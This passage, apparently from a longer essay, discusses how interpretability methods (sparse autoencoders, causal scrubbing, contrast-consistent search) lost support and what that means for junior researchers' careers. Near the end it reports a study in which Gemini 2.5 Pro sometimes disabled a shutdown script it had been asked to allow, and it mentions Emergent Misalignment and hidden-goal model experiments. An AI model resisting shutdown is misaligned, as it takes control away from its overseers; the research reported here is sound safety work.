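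By the second half of 2026, other methods were receiving more of the attention. Neuronpedia's July announcement led with the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into readable concepts. In October, another edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described an improved version of the lens, which Kola Ayonrinde had developed in a fellowship project with Lindsey. That autumn, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) argued for studying a model's own neurons directly.

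The loss of support therefore affected SAE researchers differently, depending on how they had used the method. A fellow who had used SAEs to discover something surprising about a model could still interest both DeepMind and Anthropic in 2026. A fellow whose only paper reported a slightly lower reconstruction error had less to offer either team, because DeepMind had come to doubt that such improvements mattered.

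## Other alignment methods that lost support, and their junior authors

The researchers who reported the failures of SAEs had mostly worked on the method themselves and had well-known co-authors. Two other methods lost support before 2025 in different circumstances. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, invented causal scrubbing, taught it to a group of newcomers, and turned to other work within months. Contrast-consistent search was the best-known work of a doctoral student when researchers at Google DeepMind challenged it.

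### Causal scrubbing and the REMIX program

Redwood Research first ran REMIX, a month-long program in mechanistic interpretability, in the winter of 2022–23. When Redwood announced it, it expected to accept 30 to 50 people, offered to pay them, and did not require experience in interpretability. Participants would try to explain how a small language model, probably GPT-2 small, produces a particular behavior. In one of Redwood's examples, the input describes Bob and Alice going to the store and Alice giving someone an apple, and the model predicts "Bob" as the recipient.

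Redwood wanted many people to produce such explanations in parallel, so it needed a common way to check them. It planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research participants submitted for internal review, although they could explore with any technique.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping pieces of a model's internal activity that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that receives three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks one component checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another does the same for the second number, and the model then combines the two checks. While the model processes (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace the first component's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. Anything that shouldn't matter under the explanation,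 such as the third number, can come from a random input. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows and compares the model's average performance with and without them. If performance falls, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If performance stays the same, the explanation passes the test but could still be wrong.

In the announcement, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, gave applicants several reasons for doubt. Redwood had chosen behaviors it expected to be easy to explain, a practice he called "streetlight interpretability". He suspected that language models mostly rely on huge numbers of small correlations, and thought further examples might become less useful after about ten more projects. He also wrote that Redwood was running the program partly to train people and gain experience with large projects.

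Nearly three years later, Shlegeris and Greenblatt described their growing doubts in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. In late 2022 they had applied causal scrubbing to explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the scores were much worse than they had expected. Greenblatt recalled that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. During a week's break in the program, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability was worth the effort. In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage, and by late 2023 it had published its first paper on AI control. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all.

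Causal scrubbing partly succeeded, since it was meant to expose weak explanations and did. But Redwood stopped supporting the larger project of explaining models in this way. A newcomer who had learned causal scrubbing in December therefore had a working test but fewer and fewer explanations at Redwood to use it on.

### Outside critics with Redwood's help

In March 2023, Scheurer and colleagues reported problems with causal scrubbing in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. They wrote small artificial programs whose workings they knew, so they could check whether the method was right. It worked as intended on a program that added four digits, for which the team tried 24 explanations that differed in the order of the additions. The correct explanation had an error of 0, compared with 68.2 when the team shuffled the answers, and explanations further from the truth generally did worse.

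Causal scrubbing failed on a simpler program. The program was given two bits and was supposed to return 1 if they differed and 0 otherwise, but it just returned the first bit, so it was right half the time. Scheurer and colleagues tested the false explanation that it returned the second bit. Under that explanation the first bit doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaced it with a random bit. This made the program's output random, but a random answer is also right half the time. Because average performance hadn't changed, the false explanation got a perfect score.

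This kind of cancellation is more likely when a model makes many mistakes, because the swaps can then correct some answers while spoiling others. The team recommended looking at performance on individual inputs instead of the average, and Redwood's researchers said they had started looking at individual inputs too.

According to the acknowledgments in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood gave its critics code, REMIX teaching materials and computing resources, and Shlegeris was among those who advised them. The penalty for annoying the method's inventors (*r*) was therefore low or even negative. Scheurer and colleagues still called causal scrubbing highly valuable. They may have meant it, but people who depend on a group's code and advice also have a reason to be polite.

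### What REMIX participants gained and lost

At least one REMIX project led to a full paper, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which examines how the model judges that one number is larger than another. Its authors thanked Redwood for the program, which they said had provided "many of the ideas, techniques, and collaborations" behind the work. Redwood also gave these newcomers computing and travel support afterward, while its own interest in the subject was fading.

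Participants could also get advice from outside Redwood. Nanda held calls with several REMIX teams and published a recording of one, *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, with Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain, who were studying how GPT-2 memorizes text.

This evidence is biased toward projects that went well, since people whose projects failed rarely write acknowledgments. But even those people probably lost little when Redwood changed direction. A month or two is too short to build a record around one method, so the method-specific part of their record (*m*) would have been small. The larger loss may have been the chance of a job, since Redwood had said it might hire people who did valuable research in the program, and it presumably had less use for interpretability researchers a few months later.

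Other employers and programs still wanted them. More than half of the presentations in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, a year after REMIX, involved interpretability. So the probability *q* that a reader values a method can fall sharply at the organization that taught it while staying high elsewhere. A newcomer in this position needs contacts outside the mentor's organization, and Nanda's calls may have been useful for that reason too.

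### Redwood's unpublished results

Greenblatt's own interpretability work at Redwood, for example, had discouraging results that mostly went unpublished. He wanted to know how small language models of two to four layers decide whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". He chose this question without regard to how easy the answer would be to understand, because the choice between the two words has a relatively large effect on how well a model predicts text.

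Greenblatt broke each model's prediction into the effects of single words, then of combinations of words, and read a lot of web text to find what caused these effects. He found many small rules and corrections. He saw no simple way to write them down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's behavior except by training another model.

Shlegeris had mentioned an early version of this finding in one sentence of the REMIX announcement, but most of the work was never published. It could have helped newcomers choose projects in 2023, because it suggested that the neat explanations in published papers were unusual. Greenblatt also warned that researchers often find one real mechanism and assume it is the whole explanation, without checking how much of the behavior it accounts for.

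The incentive to protect one's own method is a poor explanation for why Greenblatt and Shlegeris did not publish these results. Greenblatt had a secure position and became an open critic of interpretability. Neither gave a clear reason for not publishing, but the work was messy, building the tools took a lot of time, and they soon had projects they thought were more important. If researchers leave results unpublished even when they have little to lose, counting unpublished failures would overstate the effect of career incentives.

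Shlegeris offered another explanation for why groups report different things. He thinks he and Greenblatt tend to remember their original goal and complain when they miss it, whereas Nanda looks for papers that show something good happening. He didn't object to Nanda's approach. The contrast is too simple, since Nanda later co-wrote both papers showing that linear probes beat SAEs, but it does suggest that a mentor's temperament influences which results a fellow writes up.

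### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model believes without using known correct answers. An ordinary linear probe needs examples with known answers, which may not exist when a model knows more than its supervisors. Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Haotian Ye of Peking University contributed equally to the paper.

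The method begins with pairs of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Researchers record the model's activations for each version and subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, to remove the obvious difference in wording. A probe then converts each activation vector into a probability that the statement is true. Let *y* be the probability for the "Yes" version and *n* the probability for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs:

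Loss = (*y* + *n* − 1)² + min(*y*, *n*)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the statements is true. The second requires the smaller probability to be close to 0, because otherwise the probe could satisfy the first term by outputting 0.5 every time. If *y* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If both are 0.9, it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

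Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and five models. Its accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also began prompts with wrongly answered questions to induce more wrong answers. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was encouraging for anyone hoping to detect when a model's answers differ from what it represents internally as true.

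### The challenge from DeepMind

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. For example, a probe could ignore truth and track whether a question has an even number of letters. It would output *y* = 1 and *n* = 0 for questions that do, and *y* = 0 and *n* = 1 for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is exactly 0.

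The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they took movie reviews that CCS could classify as positive or negative and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly.

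In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, also chosen at random. The probes learned to predict what Alice thought of the movie rather than what the review said. Two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabeled data failed in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues also cited an earlier calculation by Emmons that one of these methods had been 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns's experiments. This suggested that most of CCS's performance came from the pairs of statements and that the special loss added little.

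The challenge undermined the main reason for using CCS, though it didn't invalidate the published accuracy figures. CCS was supposed to be useful when nobody knows the right answer, and in that situation a researcher can't check whether the probe has found the model's own belief or someone else's opinion. A defender of CCS could object that the prompts were designed to distract, since CCS still did well with ordinary ones. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, and a model trained to follow instructions needed several emphatic repetitions of her opinion before the effect was similarly clear.

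Some researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepted that the most prominent remaining feature might not be knowledge, and proposed normalizing the activations differently to remove distracting features. A newcomer could still write a paper on CCS, but it would have to address Farquhar and colleagues' objections.

By December 2023, when the DeepMind paper came out, Burns was already at OpenAI and the lead author of a paper on *weak-to-strong generalization*, which studies whether a strong model can learn to do better than the weaker model that supervises it. He was still working on how to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than its supervisors, but with a new method. Greenblatt had worked on a related benchmark at Redwood, and he and Shlegeris noted that Burns's paper had received far more attention.

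Burns later worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* that in April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but appointed Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining. The challenge to CCS did not end Burns's career. His paper had introduced an original idea and a question that others wanted to answer, so much of its value was in the general part, *g*, and remained despite the doubts about the method.

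### Who reported the failures, and who had new work

Neither failure was reported by a newcomer whose record depended on the method. Shlegeris and Greenblatt led the organization that had invented causal scrubbing and could choose its next project. Scheurer and colleagues had a grant and the inventors' help. Farquhar and colleagues worked at Google and criticized someone else's method, so the result did not reduce the value of their earlier papers.

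As far as their careers are visible, the people most exposed to the loss of support soon had new work. Redwood was working on other problems within months, and Burns had new results before the DeepMind paper could have affected his job prospects. The SAE critics Kantamneni and Engels more closely resemble a fellow with a one-method record, but they had senior co-authors who supported the criticism.

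These selected cases from before 2025 can't show how often newcomers suffer when a method loses support. They are easy to find partly because the people involved stayed in the field and became better known. A REMIX participant who abandoned a failed project and left research would not appear in any of these sources. Following everyone in the REMIX cohort, including those who never published, would give a much better estimate, and it would be practical with only a few dozen people.

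## The cost of changing methods and the case for staying

Burns, Kantamneni and Engels all moved to new methods and did well, but they had well-known papers or well-known co-authors. A typical fellow has one paper, a few months of funding and a mentor who teaches one set of tools. Researchers lose time, output and standing when they move to another method, and a fellow has little of any of these to spare.

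### What a change costs

One difficulty of changing methods is learning the new tools. Someone who moves from SAEs to linear probes may need only a week or two, because a probe is simple and works on the same activations. Moving instead to experiments on how training shapes a model's behavior requires learning how to train models, which could take months.

Researchers who change methods produce less while they learn the new one. In Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*, the atmospheric scientist Maria Molina describes moving from storms to climate dynamics soon after her doctorate, and says that scientists expect such a move to slow them down. Losing a month of output matters little in a doctorate, but a month is a third of a twelve-week fellowship.

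Contacts and references may count for less too, because a team in another subfield may never have heard of the researcher's mentor. The people who select applicants may also discount experience with a different method, as MATS did with its relevance multiplier.

A researcher who changes methods needs less time to learn the new one when it resembles the old one. Their contacts stay useful when the same people work on both methods, even if the techniques have little in common.

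### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025, measured how the impact of researchers' papers changes when they move away from their earlier work. The study covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. For each paper, the team counted how often it cited each journal, and compared these counts with those for the same author's papers from the previous three years:

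Pivot size = 1 − (*R*ₒₗₔ · *R*ₙₑ𝓌) / (‖*R*ₒₗₔ‖ × ‖*R*ₙₑ𝓌‖)

Each *R* is a list of citation counts, one for each journal. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited journal A six times and journal B eight times, and the new paper cites B eight times and C six times. The lists are (6, 8, 0) and (0, 8, 6). Treated as vectors, they have a dot product of 64 and each has length 10, so the pivot size is 1 − 64/100 = 0.36. It would be 0 if the new paper cited the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cited none of them.

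A 2024 version of *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* sorted papers by pivot size into 20 equal groups. It counted a paper as high-impact if it was in the top 5% of its field and year by citations. In the group with the smallest pivots, 7.4% of papers were high-impact, compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest. This drop is the *pivot penalty*. When the study compared papers by the same person, the gap between these two groups was smaller but still 3.9 percentage points.

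Few moves are as large as the gap between those groups. A more realistic example is a researcher who enters a new field in a classification of 22 broad fields. The average pivot size then rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of a high-impact paper falls by about 40%.

Neither working with new co-authors nor having a grant removed the penalty. Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person in the same journal, so that the readers were similar. The penalty was 26% smaller in this comparison, which suggests that researchers lose some impact because a new audience doesn't know them. Most of the penalty must have another cause, and a likely one is that researchers know less about the new subject.

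For newcomers, the results by career stage matter most. They come from papers published in 2010, and each compares papers by the same person:

| Years since first publication | Fall in the chance of a high-impact paper, from pivot size 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5.0 percentage points |
| 4–9 | 3.7 percentage points |
| 10 or more | 3.1 percentage points |

The penalty for changing methods seems largest for newcomers, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the difference between 5.0 and 3.1 could be due to chance. In a comparison across different people, the penalty grew slightly with career length. The safest reading is that newcomers face about the same penalty as everyone else.

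Even this may not apply to most fellows. The study includes only researchers with at least five papers, and its results by career stage cover only those with exactly five in the previous three years. Few researchers publish that much within three years of starting.

The measure also doesn't detect a change of method unless the researcher starts citing different journals. Papers on SAEs and papers on probes cite much the same conferences and preprints, so a fellow who moved from one to the other might have a pivot size close to zero. Because the database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, a computer scientist can also seem to have changed direction just by citing this year's conference instead of last year's. Hill and colleagues suggest this as a reason why three smaller areas of computing showed no penalty, although the larger ones did.

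The pivot penalty therefore probably applies better to a fellow who leaves interpretability for biosecurity than to one who replaces SAEs with probes.

### Whether the move causes the penalty

Researchers who change direction may differ from those who don't. A researcher might move because the old project is going badly or a collaborator has left, and the next paper might have done poorly even without the move. Comparing papers by the same person removes lasting differences in ability, but it can't remove the effect of setbacks like these.

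The bias can also go the other way. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) reviews contradictory findings on topic switching and warns that other differences between scientists could explain them. In one study it describes, high-performing scientists were especially likely to explore emerging and interdisciplinary topics early in their careers. Such people might do well after a move because they would have done well without it.

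To get better evidence of cause and effect, Hill and colleagues studied events that pushed researchers out of an area. They identified 164,988 authors who had cited, but not written, a paper that was later retracted, and compared them with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected authors' average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their share of high-impact papers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both effects were larger among authors who had cited the retracted paper more than once.

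These authors resemble fellows who used a method they didn't invent and then saw it lose support. But their pivots alone seem too small to explain the fall in impact. When the team compared papers by the same person, an increase in pivot size from 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a high-impact paper by about 5.3 percentage points. At that rate, an increase of 0.025 should lower the chance by only about 0.13 points, a third of the actual fall.

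Forced moves may go worse than chosen ones. The retraction may also have made these researchers' knowledge less valuable whether or not they moved. If so, much of the harm came from relying on bad work, and staying would not have prevented it.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarizes other concerns from an outside evaluator, who thought that the study covered too little about the benefits of pivoting, that the rewards might come at a different time, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that fields might be a better basis for the measure than journals. The team's additional tests answer some of these concerns, since the penalty remained when they used fields instead of journals and when they counted citations over two, five or ten years. The concern about benefits is harder to answer, because a paper's citations don't show what its author learned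 by writing it.

### Why other studies favor switching

Some studies of whole careers also suggest that changing topics early is a disadvantage. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, sorted each scientist's papers into topics by the references they shared. Scientists who switched often in their first 12 years published less overall, while those who switched often later published more. Frequent switchers had fewer citations per paper at every stage. But these scientists moved back and forth between topics for a decade, which is very different from changing once after a fellowship.

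Studies that measure originality are more favorable to switching. A paper is called disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. Yang (2025) examined 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in topic switching made papers 39% more likely to be disruptive, according to the inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) covers 3 million scientists and reports that those who stayed innovative throughout their careers were generalists and published fewer papers.

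Time spent on a first topic seems to help up to a point. *Shaping scientific careers* (Mattsson and Shibayama, 2025) surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about their doctoral and postdoctoral training and traced their publications for 15 years after the doctorate. Those who had spent a moderate time on their first topic produced the most novel work. Those who had stayed too long were less likely to make novel discoveries, even after they changed topics. Novelty tended to rise with time spent finding and framing a question and fall with time spent producing results. The last finding is a concern for fellowships in which the mentor supplies the question and the fellow mainly produces results.

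In *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi found that protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors.

These findings can all be true because the studies measured different things. Hill and colleagues measured how many citations each paper received, whereas Yang measured whether a paper displaced earlier work, which it can do without being widely cited. The pivot measure also covers only the previous three years, so a researcher who moves to a new area and stays there soon stops being counted as making large pivots.

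Suppose a researcher writes ten papers after moving, with a 2.2% chance of high impact for each of the first two and 7.4% for each of the other eight. The expected number of high-impact papers is 0.64, compared with 0.74 for someone who never moved. A small advantage in the new area could make up the difference. However, an employer may see only the first two papers if the researcher is early in their career.

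### Daniel Tan's move

In December 2024, three months before Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes, a young researcher named Daniel Tan explained in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* why he was leaving SAE work. He wanted to learn about a model's goals and beliefs, and had hoped to do so through *sparse feature circuits*, which use SAE features to trace how a model arrives at an answer.

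Tan built a tool for displaying these circuits at a hackathon. He then joined the training phase of Neel Nanda's MATS stream, where he and Jacob Drori tried to extend the approach with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what one part of a network computes. The work showed some promise, but Tan mainly concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse requests, and found little of interest.

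After six months he felt he had given the field a fair chance. He put only part of the blame on the method. He also mentioned a lack of good mentorship and collaborators, poor self-management and his own "mediocre research taste", and thought the largest problem was motivation, because he didn't enjoy working on the mathematics of the tools. Someone who enjoyed that work might reasonably have stayed.

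In a comment below the post, Tan wrote that he had learned from interpretability work not to fool himself, to improvise, and to get to a first graph quickly. He had learned little about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments. A year on SAEs is therefore probably good preparation for empirical work on probes, but less so for research that involves training models. Tan pointed out that his evidence was a sample of one.

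Tan also described mechanistic interpretability as a "bubble". He thought its researchers tended to drift toward questions that made sense only within the subfield, and that their skills appealed mainly to one another. He claimed that SAE work done outside a large AI company would probably interest nobody outside the interpretability community. This makes changing methods harder, because contacts who all work in one subfield are least useful to a researcher who leaves it. Tan recommended talking to people who don't work on interpretability.

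His own move went well. In January 2025 he was due to start in another MATS stream with Owain Evans, whose group studies how models behave and generalize, mostly without looking inside them. He was a co-author of *Emergent Misalignment*, a widely discussed paper that members of Evans's group and others released the next month. It showed that a model trained only to produce insecure code could start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

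Tan had advantages that many fellows lack. He had already published a conference paper that tested an interpretability technique critically, so his record did not depend on SAEs working. He also had a place with another mentor before he announced he was leaving. That made it safer to criticize the old method, since his next reference would come from someone with no stake in it. A fellow who has to criticize a method before finding a new mentor may take a greater risk.

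Tan wrote that the timing was frustrating. Interpretability was attracting more optimism than ever, with new kinds of SAE and startups hoping to sell products. Events the following March made his decision look wise, but he could not have foreseen them.

### The case for staying

If researchers always left a method after six months of poor results, they would rarely finish anything difficult. In an online discussion, one researcher argued that jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research, and thanked people who had taken risks on directions that didn't work out. Commenters agreed about jobs, because AI companies tend to move people to urgent work, but several disagreed about funding. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker quickly recalled about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical approaches that aim at stronger guarantees of safety.

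Money alone may not solve the problem. Other participants pointed out that ambitious proposals are hard to judge and that perhaps only a few dozen people can assess them. Those people are busy and often prefer other directions, and they find it hardest to assess a newcomer with an unusual idea and no record.

One critic thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety, since its researchers could have done something more useful. He also thought its grand aims had made people careless in their claims. Another participant thought new researchers should not be much more ambitious, and the original author agreed that narrow projects suit them because the feedback is quick.

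This discussion supports staying with a hard question more than staying with a method. The researcher who started it considered applying SAEs to a new problem, or improving them slightly, to be incremental work. A fellow who writes a third paper on reconstruction error is therefore not making the kind of sacrifice he wanted to honor.

Critics of the pragmatic turn at DeepMind and Anthropic offer a different reason to stay. Researchers who study a model's internals have to build tools and then outperform people who just prompt the model or train a classifier. If the field keeps only the methods that do best in these comparisons, it will favor whatever improves a chosen metric and may drop work that teaches us how models think. Their example is the natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions of activations can be useful, but nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words,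 and the model writing the description may make things up.

A practical test could lead a researcher to abandon a method too early, since a useful understanding of anything complicated may take longer than the test allows. But DeepMind's team had tried working without such a test and spent much of 2024 on measures from which it learned little. Someone who stays with a method to gain understanding still needs a way to notice when it isn't providing any. For a fellow with a few months of funding, a crude test now may be more useful than a better one in three years.

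### A revival that leaves SAEs behind

In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire gave people a new reason to stay in the subfield. Researchers had thought sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were necessary because of superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks researchers misread that evidence.

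The best-known early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly interpretable. A neuron in a smaller version might respond to cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect neurons in the smaller networks to respond to unrelated things.

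In a preliminary check of a large language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by a generous measure. He acknowledges that the new percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what counts as one job. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

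Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computations as sparsely with certain neurons as with SAE features, and they used those neurons to trace circuits. If that holds generally, researchers can skip training an SAE.

It is unclear how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports another Goodfire result: removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations from one type of model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters then asks which texts Goodfire used and, because safety researchers care most about unexpected behavior, suggests testing the neurons on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Neurons that are easy to interpret on ordinary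 text may not be easy to interpret on these inputs.

Researchers with one-method records can benefit from staying with an agenda even when staying with its method doesn't help them. These findings revive the aim of understanding networks in detail, which DeepMind had given up a year earlier, but they also remove the main reason for training SAEs. A fellow who knows how to trace circuits and test explanations can apply that knowledge to neurons, while one who specialized in designing SAE variants may find that the subfield has recovered without needing that work.

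### A stay-or-switch calculation

Dina, a hypothetical fellow, has trained only SAEs. Each future project is worth 3 to her career if its method keeps its support and 1 if it doesn't. She thinks SAEs will keep their support with probability *q*. The method she is considering instead has a 0.8 probability of keeping its support, so a project that uses it is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 on average. If she switched, she would give up the time for one project and lose another 0.4 because her contacts would be weaker and her experience would count for less.

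If Dina has time for *N* projects, the two choices are worth:

Stay = *N* × (1 + 2*q*)

Switch = (*N* − 1) × 2.6 − 0.4

With four projects ahead of her, switching is worth 7.4. Staying is worth less than that only if *q* is below about 0.43. The answer depends heavily on how far ahead she can plan:

| Projects Dina has time for | Value of switching | Switch if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
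| 4 | 7.4 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 0.65 |

If each project takes half a year and her funding ends in a year, Dina should stay with SAEs even if she thinks they have only a 10% chance. With five years of secure funding and the same beliefs, she should leave at once. A fellow may therefore stay with a method she doubts because she has too little funded time left to switch, rather than because she is stubborn or deceived about the method.

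Dina could also do one more SAE project and then decide. Suppose she has time for four projects, *q* is 0.5, and by the end of the next project she will know whether SAEs are keeping their support. If they are, she stays and gets a total of 12. If they aren't, she gets 1 for that project and then switches, which is worth 2 × 2.6 − 0.4 = 4.8, for a total of 5.8. Waiting is worth 8.9 on average, compared with 8.0 for always staying and 7.4 for switching immediately. Waiting is the best choice unless *q* is below about 0.26.

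Waiting helps Dina only because she will learn something. She could learn a lot about the future of SAEs from a project that compares them with a strong baseline, but she would learn almost nothing from building another variant with a lower reconstruction error. If she avoids the comparison to protect her earlier papers, she loses most of the advantage of waiting.

### When a field wants more risk than its members do

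A field may still need people to specialize in methods that will probably fail. Suppose it has 100 researchers and ten promising methods that succeed or fail independently, and it needs only one to work. Each method has a 20% chance of working if ten people specialize in it. If everyone divides their time among all ten, nobody learns any of them deeply, and each has only a 10% chance.

| | Ten specialists per method | Everyone works on everything |
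|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one method works | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% |
| Chance that a given researcher has worked on no successful method | 80% | 0.9¹⁰ = 35% |

The field does much better with specialists, but each specialist is more than twice as likely to end up with nothing that worked. A senior researcher with a permanent job may accept that risk, but a fellow who needs a job next year has good reason to refuse it, or to follow others into whichever method looks safest.

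Real methods also don't fail independently. SAEs, transcoders and the many SAE variants all owed much of their appeal to superposition, so if Cammarata is right about it, they could lose support together. If all ten methods in the example depended on the same assumption, at worst they would all succeed or fail together, and the field's chance of having a working method would drop from 89% to 20%. Each specialist would still face an 80% risk, but the field would gain little from their taking it.

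## What mentors, programs and funders can do

If a field wants newcomers to specialize in methods that may fail, the people who train and fund them can share the risk. Mentors can plan projects so that a failure comes early and still leaves the fellow with something useful. Programs and funders can give credit for documenting the failure and pay for the time it takes to learn another method. Some already do, but no study appears to have measured whether any of this makes fellows more willing to change methods or report negative results. The evidence is mostly practitioners' experience, and several of the ideas are untested proposals.

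### Starting from a question instead of a method

A fellow loses less when a method fails if the project was about a question and the method was only one way of answering it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, advises researchers to begin with a *North Star*, a goal that matters for safety, such as catching a model that hides its aims. These goals usually concern future models and can't be studied directly, so the researcher chooses a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

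A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researcher that they had moved closer to the real goal. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test, because nobody knew how low the error had to be before SAEs became useful.

The team's study of shutdown resistance shows how a project can succeed without the expected method. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal when it was warned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. To find out whether the model was really misaligned, they read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A fellow who had joined this project to use SAEs would have had a publishable result without needing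 one.

Such a project puts more of a record's value into the general part, *g*, and less into the method-specific part, *m*. The mentor has to spend time finding a suitable task and give the fellow more freedom to choose tools. The evidence is the team's account of its slow progress on SAEs. The team has no comparison group and is arguing for its own approach.

Newcomers may need more structure than experienced researchers. The team thinks purely curiosity-driven research requires more research taste. As a compromise, it often recommends that people at an early stage pick a setting that is likely to be useful, work on a tentative proxy task for a few days, and then decide whether to keep the task.

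### Running the simple baseline in the first week

Google DeepMind's summary of the approach recommends trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only if those fail. The simple methods include prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe, and steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations). Smith and his co-authors suggest spending a few days on them, even when the researcher chose the problem because it seemed to need a special technique. They admit that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are biased toward sophisticated methods.

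The timing of a baseline comparison matters as much to a fellow as the comparison itself. A baseline that beats the mentor's method in week one threatens only a few days of work. By week nine the same result threatens the whole project, and even an honest fellow may find reasons not to run the baseline. Fellows who arrive with earlier papers on the method have something to lose even in week one, so mentors could make the baseline a fixed part of every project rather than leave the decision to the fellow.

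This takes less than a week and very little computing. It also gives the fellow some experience with a second method, which makes it easier to change methods later.

### Agreeing in advance on when to stop

DeepMind's team sets a time limit before exploring a new direction. According to Smith and his co-authors, it aims to know within two weeks whether the direction is working and drops it if there are no promising signs. They recommend discussing the decision with someone outside the project. A researcher who wants to continue without having found a proxy task should set a second deadline and not extend it. Nanda argues that researchers need a way to find out quickly when an idea is failing, because most of what they could try is not fruitful.

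At the start of a project, a mentor and fellow could write down what result would end it and a promise to write up a negative result together. No fellowship appears to require this. It would mainly lower *r*, the risk of losing the mentor's goodwill, because the mentor would have accepted the possibility of failure before knowing the outcome. Registered reports in psychology use the same principle, and they contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers.

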